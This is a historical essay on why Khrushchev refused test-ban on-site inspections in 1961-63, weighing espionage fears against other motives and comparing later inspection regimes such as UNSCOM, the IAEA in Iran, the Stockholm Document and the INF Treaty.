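Khrushchev answered that the Americans already knew where his few rocket bases were and could arrange to inspect them all. Suppose there were ten zones and all the bases were in three of them. Inspectors who picked three zones at random would see 30 per cent of the bases on average, but if they knew which zones to pick, they could see every base and still keep to the 30 per cent limit. Thompson's counterarguments did not persuade him, perhaps because the limit applied to territory and the missiles he was worried about were not spread evenly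 across it.

Khrushchev also objected that checking a 30 per cent cut would reveal the original total. Thompson replied that the check did not require inspecting all the missiles. He was right, but the zone declarations would still have added up to the number Khrushchev wanted to hide. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers that summer. To get credit for destroying 11 of them, it would have had to admit that only 27 were left.

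A test-ban inspector would only have had to find out what caused one tremor, not count weapons. The objection about weapon totals therefore did not apply, but the objection about who chose where to inspect did.

### How much of the country seven inspections would open

In private talks before the March speech, the Americans had said that a search area might need to be 700 to 800 square kilometres, because they were giving up an international grid of control posts and thought that national networks might locate tremors less accurately. After reviewing the science, they reduced the area to 500 square kilometres, about 0.002 percent of the Soviet Union's 22.4 million.

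| Terms | Inspections a year | Area of each (sq km) | Total (sq km) | Share of Soviet territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1961 draft, at its largest | 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.045% |
| Seven inspections at the earlier, larger area | 7 | 800 | 5,600 | 0.025% |
| American terms of March 1963 | 7 | 500 | 3,500 | 0.016% |
| Khrushchev's upper offer, at the same area | 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.007% |

At the rate proposed in March 1963, inspectors would have needed 6,400 years to search the whole Soviet Union. Seven inspections a year instead of three would have let them search another 2,000 square kilometres annually, equal to a square with sides of about 45 kilometres.

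The other side would choose which places to inspect, and a spy needs to see only the few that interest him. The danger therefore depends on how freely that side could choose, and these shares would be enough to judge it only if the places were picked at random.

If 50 missile sites were scattered evenly across the Soviet Union, seven random searches a year, each covering 1/44,800 of the country, would include a missile site about once in 128 years. If the Americans could send inspectors anywhere and had a good idea where to look, they could visit seven of the 50 sites every year.

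The actual terms fell between these extremes, because the Americans could choose only places where there had been an unidentified tremor. Dean's upper estimate was 75 such tremors a year. With that many search areas to choose from, one would include a missile site about once in 12 years. If the Soviets also wanted to hide barracks, radar stations, airfields and weapons factories, and there were 1,000 such places, the Americans could usually choose from one or two search areas a year that included one.

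The even scatter is the weakest assumption here. Most of the unidentified tremors were expected around Kamchatka, while the first ICBM complex, at Plesetsk, was on the other side of the country in a region with few earthquakes. An inspector following tremors would rarely have come near the missiles that Khrushchev most wanted to protect. He might have come near other secrets, since Kamchatka had a Pacific Fleet submarine base and a range where Soviet test missiles dropped their warheads. The peninsula covers about 270,000 square kilometres, so if all seven inspections went there, they would search 1.3 per cent of it each year, a much larger share than the figure for the whole country.

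This makes Kennedy's request for the right to inspect tremors outside the earthquake zones look more threatening, because launch sites were more likely to be outside those zones.

Inventing a tremor near a place they wanted to see would have been risky for the Americans, because they had to submit records from at least four seismic stations and Soviet instruments would have been recording the same ground. They might have got away with shifting the estimated location of a real tremor by a few kilometres, since the science left that much room for error. For the most part, though, they could have used an inspection to spy on a site only if a real earthquake had happened near it.

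### What American officials expected to learn

American officials began with much broader demands. In March 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser, Killian, sent the White House a working group's findings on whether anyone could monitor a halt to testing (*Transmittal of Report*, 1958). The physicist Hans Bethe chaired the group, which included members from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. They wanted about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, immediate access for mobile teams to any area suspected of a secret underground test, and occasional flights over both countries.

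The group justified all of this by the need to detect tests. Its report's table of contents has a heading on what the Soviet Union might gain through espionage, but none on what the United States might gain through inspection. The members also accepted that building such a system would disclose American detection methods that were still secret. These points are weak evidence that nobody was thinking about gathering intelligence on other matters, because censors have removed long passages from the released copy.

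The members included Scoville, who represented the CIA, and Doyle Northrup of AFOAT-1, the Air Force unit that ran the secret American system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. Others came from the weapons laboratories. Washington would have had trouble finding fourteen experts who could recognise a hidden nuclear test without drawing on such organisations. Burr and Montford recount that Khrushchev complained to the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments that were "seeking to introduce spies into USSR". He had no proof about the scientists' motives, but he was right that many of the relevant experts were government employees.

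An expert could also have provided intelligence without behaving like a spy. The CIA routinely interviewed Americans who had travelled in the Soviet Union, and it could have asked a returning seismologist what he had noticed from the helicopter. Kennedy could sincerely promise to keep inspection separate from intelligence, but the promise would have been difficult to keep because inspectors would remember what they saw.

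Scoville's account of the 1958 Geneva experts' meeting is suggestive but doesn't show that the CIA planned to use inspectors. Its introductory line describes the experts' conclusions as "pregnant with latent purport for intelligence", but the article never explains the phrase or proposes that inspectors collect anything besides evidence of tests. Readers whose job was to follow the Soviet weapons programme had good reason to care about detection methods even without such a plan.

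Scoville writes that the Western scientists wanted aircraft to collect radioactive debris, because air samples had worked well and samples from the ground were less reliable. The Soviet scientists insisted that ground stations were enough. Scoville attributes this to fear that the aircraft would gather intelligence, and Western delegates privately assured them that they were not seeking unrestricted flights over the Soviet Union. After several weeks the Soviet side agreed to a compromise in which the host country would use its own aircraft on routes fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board.

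The private assurance may well have been honest, since there was a sound technical case for the aircraft. But American U-2s had begun flying over the Soviet Union without permission two years earlier, and the delegates were asking Moscow to trust their government about aerial spying while it was deceiving the public about it.

A Western proposal to use radio telescopes and active radio systems to detect explosions at very high altitude led to what Scoville calls the most violent session of the conference. The session was supposed to last a few minutes, but it ran from ten on a Saturday morning until after eight in the evening and ended without agreement. Scoville again thought the Soviet delegates probably feared the equipment could be used to gather intelligence. The West gave way over the weekend, and the final report recommended no high-altitude method for the control system because nobody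 had enough experimental data.

Other American evidence points more clearly to an interest in collateral intelligence. In a 1951 estimate about a different inspection scheme, the CIA expected inspectors to learn about the Soviet economy and the quality of Soviet forces. Eisenhower hoped that inspection would open Soviet society to outside observers. Together, these papers make it likely that American officials expected test-ban inspectors to gather more than seismic data, and that some of them welcomed the prospect. None of the papers contains a plan to place intelligence officers or hidden equipment in a test-ban team, but this is only weak evidence that no such plan existed, because an intelligence agency would be slow to release one.

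### Inspectors and American intelligence in Iraq

Events in the 1990s give better evidence of how Washington might use an inspectorate. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Rolf Ekéus, a Swede, ran it until 1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian, succeeded him. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it borrowed experts and equipment from governments, including a U-2 reconnaissance plane from the United States.

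In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to reporters that American spies had worked in the inspection teams. That March, Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported that the technicians who built relay stations for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras had been American intelligence operatives. He wrote that they had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge.

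UNSCOM also eavesdropped for its own purposes. Its inspectors used radio scanners to hear whether Iraqi guards were moving weapons or documents out of their way. This was within their mandate, since Iraq was obstructing them. But units that helped conceal weapons and documents also protected Saddam Hussein, so a recording that helped inspectors find hidden weapons could also help someone find him. Ekéus said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had pressed the inspectors for information outside their mandate, including Saddam's whereabouts.

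It is less certain how Washington used this information. American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, targeting, among others, units responsible for Saddam's security. William Arkin, a military analyst, argued soon afterwards that information from the inspections had shaped the target list. The American government denied using UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi regime. The choice of targets fits Arkin's argument, but the United States could also have identified them through satellites, defectors and its own listening posts.

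The established facts alone support one premise of the Soviet case, that the American government would exploit an inspectorate if it could. They also support Khrushchev's doubts about neutral officials. He had told McCloy that an international chief could not protect the Soviet Union from Western intelligence, and according to Gellman, UNSCOM's leaders did not know about the hidden antennas.

A test-ban team would probably have had fewer opportunities to spy than UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission, had in Iraq. UNSCOM worked in a defeated country for more than seven years, with a permanent headquarters in Baghdad and cameras in Iraqi factories. It could demand entry to almost any site at short notice. A team on Kamchatka would have had a few weeks in one small area, with as many Soviet observers as inspectors.

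The black boxes were more like the Iraqi relay stations. They would have been permanent and partly foreign-made, and technicians from the other side would have visited them regularly. Since the recorders were sealed, the host could not have checked inside at will. Moscow could have asked for the right to take apart a few randomly chosen units before installation. Without interfering with the seismic readings, that would have made hidden equipment much riskier to use.

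### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has made similar charges against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

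Iranian officials also alleged that the agency had passed confidential information to Israel and that its director general, Rafael Grossi, had helped prepare the way for the attack. Iran's intelligence ministry said that Israeli documents it held proved the collaboration. The agency rejected the accusations, which remain unproven. The timing of the board's vote does not prove them, since the vote concerned Iran's compliance and the board's members are governments, not inspectors.

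The attackers did not need inspectors to find the plants, because an Iranian exile group had revealed Natanz in 2002 and the American, British and French leaders had announced Fordow's existence in 2009. But governments did learn from the inspectors' regular reports how much enriched uranium Iran had and how its enrichment plants were operating. That information could help someone decide what to bomb, even if every inspector did his job honestly.

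IAEA inspectors have to study the plants that an attacker would most want to destroy, so rules against spying cannot remove the danger that their knowledge will help an attacker. A test-ban inspector would have been looking for the remains of a bomb that had already exploded, which an attacker would have had no reason to target. The risk to the Soviet Union came from what else he might see near the site or on the way there, and most of the proposed safeguards dealt with that.

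## Whether espionage was the real reason for refusal

Test-ban inspectors could have seen things that Moscow wanted to hide, though probably few of its missiles. That does not establish that Khrushchev refused inspections for that reason. People who dealt with him suspected other motives, including a wish to go on testing, a taste for propaganda, trouble with his generals, the quarrel with China, and hurt pride. The seven months from December 1962 to July 1963 offer the best evidence for judging these explanations, because he agreed to a few inspections and then withdrew his agreement.

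### The offer of two or three inspections

On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the end of the Cuban crisis made it possible to settle "a far simpler question", that of nuclear tests. He offered two or three inspections a year and seems to have thought that this would be enough for an agreement. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, had believed after talks with Arthur Dean that the United States might accept between two and four. Dean said that he had mentioned only eight to ten.

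Kennedy passed on Dean's denial in his reply of 28 December. He noted that Washington had come down from a range of 12 to 20 inspections and said he had hoped Moscow would move up from the two or three it had mentioned "some time ago". *Towards a Test Ban*, an unsigned student article in The Harvard Crimson, dated the earlier Soviet offer to 1959–1961. Khrushchev kept to his figure on 7 January 1963, writing that he still thought inspection unnecessary and was agreeing to a quota "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences".

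Soviet officials blamed Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, as well as Dean for the confusion. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, went to Moscow that December on a private mission for the Vatican, and Khrushchev sent him to talk to an official named Zhukov. *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records what Cousins told Rusk afterwards. According to Zhukov, Khrushchev was convinced that three inspections and three automatic stations would fully satisfy the Americans. Zhukov claimed that Wiesner had told him two or three inspections would be enough, and said Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy turned the offer down. This evidence is third-hand, and its dates are hard to reconcile, since Kennedy's reply went out only at the very end of December. Even so, the complaint about Wiesner makes it more likely that Khrushchev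 really believed his offer met American demands.

Kennedy and Macmillan tried again in a joint letter of 15 April, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They thought the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve", and raised the neutral Geneva delegations' idea of a quota covering several years. With 15 inspections over three years, for example, the West could have used eight in a year with many doubtful tremors and two in a quiet one. The department also told its ambassador to reply, if the old grievance came up, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept two to four. The ambassadors delivered the letter on 24 April. A press report of the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cited informed sources who called Khrushchev's first reaction "not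 encouraging".

On 24 June Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that Khrushchev was offended by the misunderstanding, which Kennedy attributed to possible language difficulties, and had apparently withdrawn his offer of three inspections (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy and German Chancellor Adenauer*, 1963). Three weeks later Khrushchev told Harriman that he would not agree to a single inspection and that the whole question was outdated, though he would still accept black boxes.

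The rival explanations lead one to expect different things of those months.

| Explanation | A few inspections offered, December 1962 | Offer withdrawn, July 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of espionage | Unexpected, unless a few visits were a tolerable risk | Expected if the danger had grown or the reward had shrunk |
| Wish to go on testing openly | Unexpected | Expected, since underground tests would stay legal |
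| Plan to cheat under a treaty | Expected, since three visits would probably miss a secret test | Unexpected |
| Propaganda only | Expected, if the West was sure to refuse | Unexpected, since a refused offer costs nothing to maintain |
| Opposition at home | Expected only if Khrushchev overruled his critics | Expected if the critics had gained ground |
| Quarrel with China | No clear expectation | Expected if he wanted a treaty quickly |
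| Resentment over the numbers | Expected, as the price he thought Dean had named | Expected, though sooner |

### Testing and cheating

Khrushchev was under pressure to test in 1961. According to the *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, he said that his scientists had proposed a 100-megaton bomb and wanted test explosions to develop it. He had told them that the Americans might begin testing, which would help the Soviet Union. The Americans did not, but he resumed testing five weeks after the conversation. A wish to test is therefore a good explanation for why Moscow proposed a treaty that autumn on terms the West was almost certain to reject.

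The explanation that Moscow refused inspection in order to keep testing is harder to apply to the summer of 1963. Khrushchev told Harriman that there had been enough tests and that more were hardly necessary. He said this to explain why a test ban would not end the arms race, since both sides already knew enough to go on building weapons. He would have had no reason to make that point if he were trying to sell the treaty. In June, however, Kennedy had told Adenauer that there were some indications of Soviet preparations for new tests. Moscow could have been preparing in case the talks failed.

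Khrushchev's response to a British proposal gives more support to the idea that he wanted to keep underground tests legal. Hailsham suggested that scientists from the three countries meet to narrow their differences over how to identify underground explosions, and Harriman said it would help if the Soviet Union had a new method. If Khrushchev believed that instruments alone could verify a comprehensive ban, the meeting was an easy chance to prove it and get such a ban without inspectors. He declined, saying the scientists would only exchange polite views. He may have lacked the evidence, or he may have been content, like the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, to leave underground tests out of a treaty.

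A plan to cheat would explain why Khrushchev accepted three inspections that winter and refused seven, but not why he then signed a treaty that let the Americans go on testing underground without limit. Suppose there are 60 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and five of them are really bombs. If the inspectors choose at random, three visits have a 23 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven have a 47 per cent chance. Even at the right site they might find no proof. A government that planned to cheat therefore had a motive to allow only three visits. But it also needed a treaty that bound the other side, so it would have kept the offer open, and perhaps raised it to four, to get the Americans to stop testing.

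### Disarmament as a slogan

Arkady Shevchenko worked on disarmament in the Soviet foreign ministry and defected to the United States in 1978. In *Breaking with Moscow*, an extract from his memoir in Time magazine, he describes complaining to Khrushchev that propaganda for general and complete disarmament was replacing real talks. They were on the ship taking the Soviet delegation to New York in 1960. Khrushchev grinned and conceded that he did not think either side would ever give up all its weapons. He said, "A seductive slogan is the most powerful political instrument."

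If Shevchenko remembered this correctly, Khrushchev did not expect total disarmament to happen. That would greatly weaken the promise he made to McCloy the following summer, that inspectors could go anywhere in the country once all weapons were gone.

In the same conversation, Khrushchev described work on two levels, with the propaganda campaign resting on real negotiations over limited steps. A test ban was one such step. Shevchenko's evidence therefore counts against the view that Khrushchev had no interest in an agreement on testing, although people often quote the remark about slogans to support that view.

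Gromyko comes across as more cynical. Moscow had announced a step that it had recently said it could not take without falling behind the United States. When Shevchenko asked how to explain the change, Gromyko answered testily, according to the Time extract, that no explanation was necessary because the main objective was the political effect. Soviet positions could evidently change without a new assessment of the military risk, so the withdrawal of July 1963 does not necessarily mean that anyone in Moscow had discovered a new danger in inspectors.

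Soviet leaders also used the charge of espionage as propaganda. Shevchenko writes that they had known about the U-2 flights for years, and that Gromyko advised Khrushchev to protest rather than shoot a plane down. Khrushchev overruled him. After the plane was shot down, Khrushchev hid the fact that the pilot was alive so that Eisenhower would deny the flights and look like a liar. He exploited the incident skilfully, but his grievance was real.

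Bloomfield and colleagues considered the possibility that Moscow took conciliatory positions on disarmament to reduce tension, without intending to accept significant inspection. The December offer would fit this explanation if Khrushchev had expected Kennedy to refuse, but what Kuznetsov and Zhukov reported suggests that he expected Kennedy to accept. The withdrawal of the offer fits even less well, because offering three inspections was good propaganda as long as the West kept refusing. Kennedy also understood the value of having the other side take the blame, and told Adenauer that if the Moscow talks failed, he wanted the Soviets to be held responsible.

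### Generals, ideologists and Beijing

Khrushchev had enemies at home who might have made it politically too risky for him to accept inspection. After his visit to the United States in 1959, he began cutting the armed forces by 1.2 million men. Shevchenko heard from a navy captain that officers had wept in Leningrad as workers cut up nearly finished cruisers and destroyers for scrap. He adds that ideologists in the party's Central Committee were also alarmed, because a smaller navy could do less for Moscow's allies in the Third World. Zhukov told Cousins that "the Chairman has to have some results for his policy" of seeking agreements with the West, and that without them the Soviet attitude would change.

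The pressure continued into July 1963. Khrushchev told Harriman that he was reducing spending on missiles, and that his military had suggested that same day that he spend more on other armaments instead. He said the military would keep making demands unless somebody curbed its appetites.

None of these complaints mentions inspectors. They show that Khrushchev could not risk looking foolish, which may have made Kennedy's refusal more painful, but they do not show that the generals vetoed an inspection quota. Zhukov also had an interest in what he said. By hinting that Khrushchev would turn hostile without a success, he was asking for a concession, even though he insisted that he was not making a threat.

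Khrushchev was also under pressure from China. According to Shevchenko's friends in the Central Committee, the Chinese accused him in Beijing in 1959 of sacrificing revolution for détente with the imperialists. In the summer of 1963, Kennedy and Harriman both thought China was the key to the test ban, but they drew opposite conclusions. Kennedy told Adenauer in June that Khrushchev's real problem was that he could not bring the Chinese along, which made China an obstacle to a treaty. Harriman telegraphed on 18 July that Khrushchev wanted a treaty because of his battle with the Chinese. The State Department quotes Harriman's theory that Khrushchev would get as many countries as possible to sign, and so isolate China on an issue that aroused strong feelings in poorer countries.

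Events favoured Harriman's version, since Khrushchev did sign. Khrushchev himself gave little away. When Harriman asked about China at their meeting on 15 July, he looked round the table, asked where the Chinese were, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. The quarrel with China helps explain why he wanted a treaty that summer and would accept one that left out underground tests. It may also have made American inspectors more embarrassing to him, since the Chinese were already accusing him of weakness towards Washington. But it cannot explain why Moscow first objected to inspectors, because it had complained of inspection as spying when the alliance with China was still in good order.

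### An offended leader

Resentment best fits the sequence of events. Khrushchev made an offer that he thought the Americans had invited, they asked for more than twice as much, and he withdrew it. Rusk's note of Zhukov's complaint and Kennedy's remark to Adenauer independently describe Khrushchev as hurt. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from the minutes of the Soviet leadership's meetings, also give great weight to his temperament. A review of their book published by the Hudson Institute says they portray him as unstable and mercurial, with moods that kept the world in a state of tension.

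Attributing the withdrawal to Khrushchev's temperament presents difficulties. He repeated his offer on 7 January, after Kennedy had corrected him about Dean's numbers, so he did not withdraw it in a sudden fit of anger. By spring the Americans had come down to seven inspections and were suggesting ways around the remaining gap, which ought to have soothed him a little. Temperament can also account for almost anything a leader does, so it has to be used carefully as an explanation. It may well explain why Khrushchev dropped the quota, but it doesn't explain why he had fixed it at two or three, or why he had rejected inspection altogether in November 1961, a year before the misunderstanding with Dean.

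### Railway junctions but not launch pads

Khrushchev's proposal to admit foreign observers to the Soviet Union is more revealing than the Soviet speeches about spies. *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* records that on 27 July 1961 he told McCloy he was ready to accept inspectors at railway junctions, highways, ports and airfields to watch for troops massing for a sudden attack. The inspections would not cover missiles or missile bases. On 15 July 1963, minutes after refusing even one test-ban inspection, he offered Harriman almost the same list, this time within agreed zones and in return for Soviet observers in the West. Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included. Khrushchev said no, because the posts were meant to detect concentrations of forces, and missiles on fixed launch pads could not be concentrated.

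His reason is logical, since an observer looking for a build-up of tanks does not need to visit a silo. But he would also have wanted this exclusion if his main worry was targeting, and in 1961 he gave that sort of reason, saying that missiles were now the country's main weapons.

Khrushchev twice proposed stationing foreign observers at control posts, including at railway junctions. An observer at a junction would have seen far more military traffic than a seismologist spending five weeks in the hills of Kamchatka. He would have been there all year, and the army could not have stopped using the railway. The proposal therefore counts against the broadest version of the espionage claim, that any inspector on Soviet soil was an unacceptable danger. It supports a narrower version, that Khrushchev wanted to keep foreigners away from missiles and perhaps also to know in advance where they would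 be. Unlike a test-ban team, observers at control posts would stay in places that Moscow had agreed to, as would the black boxes he was still willing to accept.

Khrushchev also stood to gain from the posts, because Soviet observers would have watched the roads and airfields of NATO countries. At the same meeting, he suggested that the two sides agree on force levels in East and West Germany, where he had reason to fear a build-up. Moscow would have learned much less of what it wanted to know from a test-ban inspection in Nevada. Khrushchev seems to have tolerated some exposure when he expected to gain something in return.

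Khrushchev may never have expected to have to honour the offer. *Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964* (Wettig 2016), a German edition of Soviet records, includes a conversation of March 1963 in which he told the British ambassador, Humphrey Trevelyan, that measures against surprise attack were unthinkable until there was a peace treaty with Germany. The West would not sign one on his terms. In July he told Harriman that he was not raising the German treaty or making it a condition, but that he did not want to discuss the posts then. So the terms shifted, and nobody tested whether he meant the offer.

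Khrushchev's offer to admit observers at ports and railway junctions also doesn't rule out a wish to test in secret. Those observers would have had little chance of finding a bomb in a remote tunnel, so a government that planned to cheat on a test ban could have admitted them without worrying. We can learn from the offer what kind of espionage Khrushchev feared, if he feared it, but much less about whether that fear outweighed his other motives.

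### Three visits but not seven

Since Khrushchev was willing to risk two or three visits for a treaty, anyone who defends his refusal of seven on security grounds has to explain what the additional visits would have exposed. One possible answer is that with only two or three visits a year, the other side might have had to use them all on the most suspicious tremors, leaving none for sites that interested its intelligence services. But Khrushchev did not make this argument in his letter of 7 January. Nor does the figure of two or three look like the result of a calculation, since it had been around for years while Western estimates of the number of suspicious tremors changed a good deal.

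Khrushchev's letter suggests why he would accept three inspections but not seven. He wrote that inspection was unnecessary but that he would accept a little of it to get the Americans to sign. He did not claim that three inspections were safe and seven were not. On this reading, the quota was a political gesture and did not depend on what a fourth inspection might have revealed. Khrushchev thought he had already been told how many inspections Kennedy required.

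If Khrushchev was willing to let in three foreign teams a year merely to remove a difference with Washington, his offer was consistent with his objection to espionage. But it weakens the claim that espionage was the real reason for refusal, because he must have thought the country could survive what the teams saw. He might still have disliked inspection intensely, and accepted a few short visits while refusing a lasting foreign presence.

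The gesture also makes the withdrawal easier to understand. By July 1963 Khrushchev was ready to sign a three-environment ban, which would bring him most of the political benefit of a test-ban treaty without any inspectors. He had made the concession only to get an agreement, so it no longer had a purpose. This explains why he called inspection "outdated", even if the threat from spies had not grown and he had no sudden wish to test. The explanation does assume that he was reluctant to admit inspectors, since otherwise he would have had no reason to prefer the smaller treaty. He was most plausibly reluctant because he feared exposing targets and weakness. Resentment over the numbers probably made the decision easier.

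### What the Soviet archives have added

Moscow rejected a ban without inspections when the West offered one in August 1962, but accepted one in August 1963. Wettig attributes the change to Khrushchev's policy on Germany. Until the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev had made other agreements with the West wait for a settlement of the German question on his terms. After it, he recognised that the balance of power was against him. He kept his German demands but stopped holding up other agreements over them, which in Wettig's view made the treaty possible. This account is persuasive about the timing, although the conversation with Trevelyan shows that Khrushchev was still using the old condition in March. It treats the test ban as one part of a larger policy in which inspection was not the decisive issue. Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity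 for détente.

New records are still appearing, such as the Soviet notes of the McCloy conversations, which the historian Sergey Radchenko contributed to a digital archive and which went online only in March 2025. Wettig cautions that interpreters usually wrote up such records afterwards from notes, and that Khrushchev or an aide checked only the most important. The Arms Control Association, an American group that works for arms agreements, writes that the Kremlin was "deeply suspicious" of inspections as a cover for espionage, and Soviet leaders did express that suspicion in the conversations. To learn how much it influenced their decisions, a historian would want to know what they told one another when they approved the offer of December 1962 and when they dropped it, and whether the General Staff ever worked out what three inspections would reveal.

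Wettig notes that Khrushchev's formal statements, unlike what he said in conversation, mostly followed decisions by the Presidium, the party's ruling committee. He wrote in 2016 that the essential Russian documents on the Cuban crisis were still closed. Khrushchev offered Kennedy two or three inspections less than two months after that crisis ended and presented the offer as a consequence of it, so those documents may contain some of the reasoning behind it.

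## What happened when Moscow accepted inspectors

If the Soviet Union refused inspectors because secrecy protected a weak force, it should have objected less as the force grew. By 1972 it had about 1,600 ICBM launchers built or under construction, compared with 1,054 American ones, and the United States could count the Soviet launchers by satellite. Yet Moscow did not accept mandatory inspections until 1986.

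The delay is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because Washington seldom asked for inspection in those years. Shearer explains in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (1985) that the agreements of the 1970s mostly covered things satellites could check.

When the Americans asked for inspections, Moscow made some concessions. In a 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, it agreed to admit American observers to some of the largest projects. In talks on a comprehensive test ban between 1977 and 1980, it accepted sealed seismic stations on its soil, and inspections that the host could refuse if it gave reasons. But the 1976 treaty did not take effect until 1990, and the talks ended without a treaty. By the time Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, Moscow had softened its objection but had not yet admitted an American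 inspector.

### Stockholm and Semipalatinsk

The first breakthrough was an agreement on armies, the Stockholm Document, which 35 states, including both superpowers, signed in September 1986. It was meant to make a surprise attack in Europe harder to prepare. Under its rules, which Harahan (2019) describes in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a state planning an exercise with more than 17,000 troops had to announce it 42 days ahead and invite observers. Any other signatory could also send four officers to inspect, and the host could not refuse.

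No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Khrushchev had also offered Kennedy at most three. The signatories carried out five inspections in 1987, including one by the Americans at a Soviet exercise near Minsk that August.

These officers were looking for troop concentrations, which Khrushchev had offered to let foreigners watch for at railway junctions and ports. The host could still close sensitive installations to them. But unlike Khrushchev's observers, whose locations Moscow would have known in advance, the Stockholm inspectors chose where to go and arrived at short notice. Moscow had also given up the right to decide whether to invite inspectors, a right it had insisted on in 1962.

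A few months earlier, the Soviet Academy of Sciences had agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American seismologists began recording there in July 1986. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests the previous August, so they measured earthquakes, background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during each test.

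The visiting scientists did not represent their government, which no longer wanted a comprehensive test ban. Gorbachev had said in January 1986 that he would accept on-site inspection to verify one. The Reagan administration replied that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. Moscow had offered the inspections Kennedy had asked for, but there was still no treaty. Settling the inspection dispute would therefore not have been enough to produce a ban under every American president, though this does not show that Kennedy had been insincere.

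### Inspectors at the missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and Reagan signed on 8 December 1987, went much further. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The most important were the Soviet SS-20, which could reach most Western European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union, and the American Pershing II and cruise missiles that NATO began deploying in response in 1983.

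From July 1988 the Americans had 60 days to send ten-person teams to 130 Soviet missile sites and related facilities in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams could visit 31 American ones. Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one plant in the other for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the SS-20 had been assembled, and the Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where Pershing II motors had been made. The encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports more than 230 inspections in the first year. According to Brookings (2016), the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles by June 1991 and the United States 846.

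This arrangement largely fit Khrushchev's position. He had told McCloy that inspectors should see only the weapons a country was giving up at the time, and most of the sites on the INF list held missiles that were about to be scrapped. Abolishing the missiles completely also eased McCloy's problem of hidden totals. Dewey (1987) worried in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that Moscow might have 800 SS-20 launchers when the West believed it had 440. Under a complete ban, a single SS-20 found after the deadline would prove a violation, whatever the original total.

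Votkinsk did not fit Khrushchev's rule. The plant also made the SS-25, an ICBM the Soviet Union was keeping, and the first stages of the two missiles were practically identical. Brookings notes that this came out only in the last weeks of the talks and could have wrecked the treaty. The two sides resolved the problem by letting Americans watch what left the factory. Inspectors could not enter the production areas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included*, but foreign officers were now living outside a working ICBM plant.

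Inspectors still posed an espionage risk. Harahan writes that the new American inspection agency recruited former military attachés and specialists on the Soviet Union. Its first director, General Roland Lajoie, had been army attaché in Moscow and had headed the American military liaison mission in Berlin, whose officers toured East Germany to observe Soviet forces. A Soviet sentry shot one of those officers dead in 1985. Khrushchev would have called such people spies, with some justification, but Gorbachev's government admitted them. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie recalls taking a team to the Kapustin Yar test range in August 1988 to watch the destruction of a Soviet missile, and having complete access to it during a preliminary inspection.

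Sources disagree about how willing Moscow was to accept inspections. The National Security Archive (2019), which published Soviet and American records of the talks, writes that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting their proposal for inspections at any time and place. In April 1987 Gorbachev offered Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, a stricter system than Washington was prepared for. Brookings describes Soviet negotiators who claimed to favour verification but brought few concrete ideas and often resisted American ones. Dewey complained that August that Moscow's conduct at Geneva did not yet match its words. Both accounts can be right, since Gorbachev could make a sweeping offer in conversation and leave his delegation to argue over individual gates and buildings.

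### Washington has second thoughts

Some American officials had doubted the value of inspection before Moscow changed its position. In August 1985 one of them sent the CIA director Shearer's monograph with a note. He called the Soviet Union "inherently hostile and neurotic about secrecy and deception", and asked why anyone would want a treaty with Moscow so sweeping that it required inspectors.

Even so, the American proposal of March 1987 was sweeping. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that each side would station about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's facilities and could inspect any suspicious site on demand. An official conceded that Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but said the Americans would then ask to see the headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet security service. He expected Moscow to hold back because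 the Soviets "stand more to lose than gain." He was relying on the Soviet Union being the more closed country to protect American secrets.

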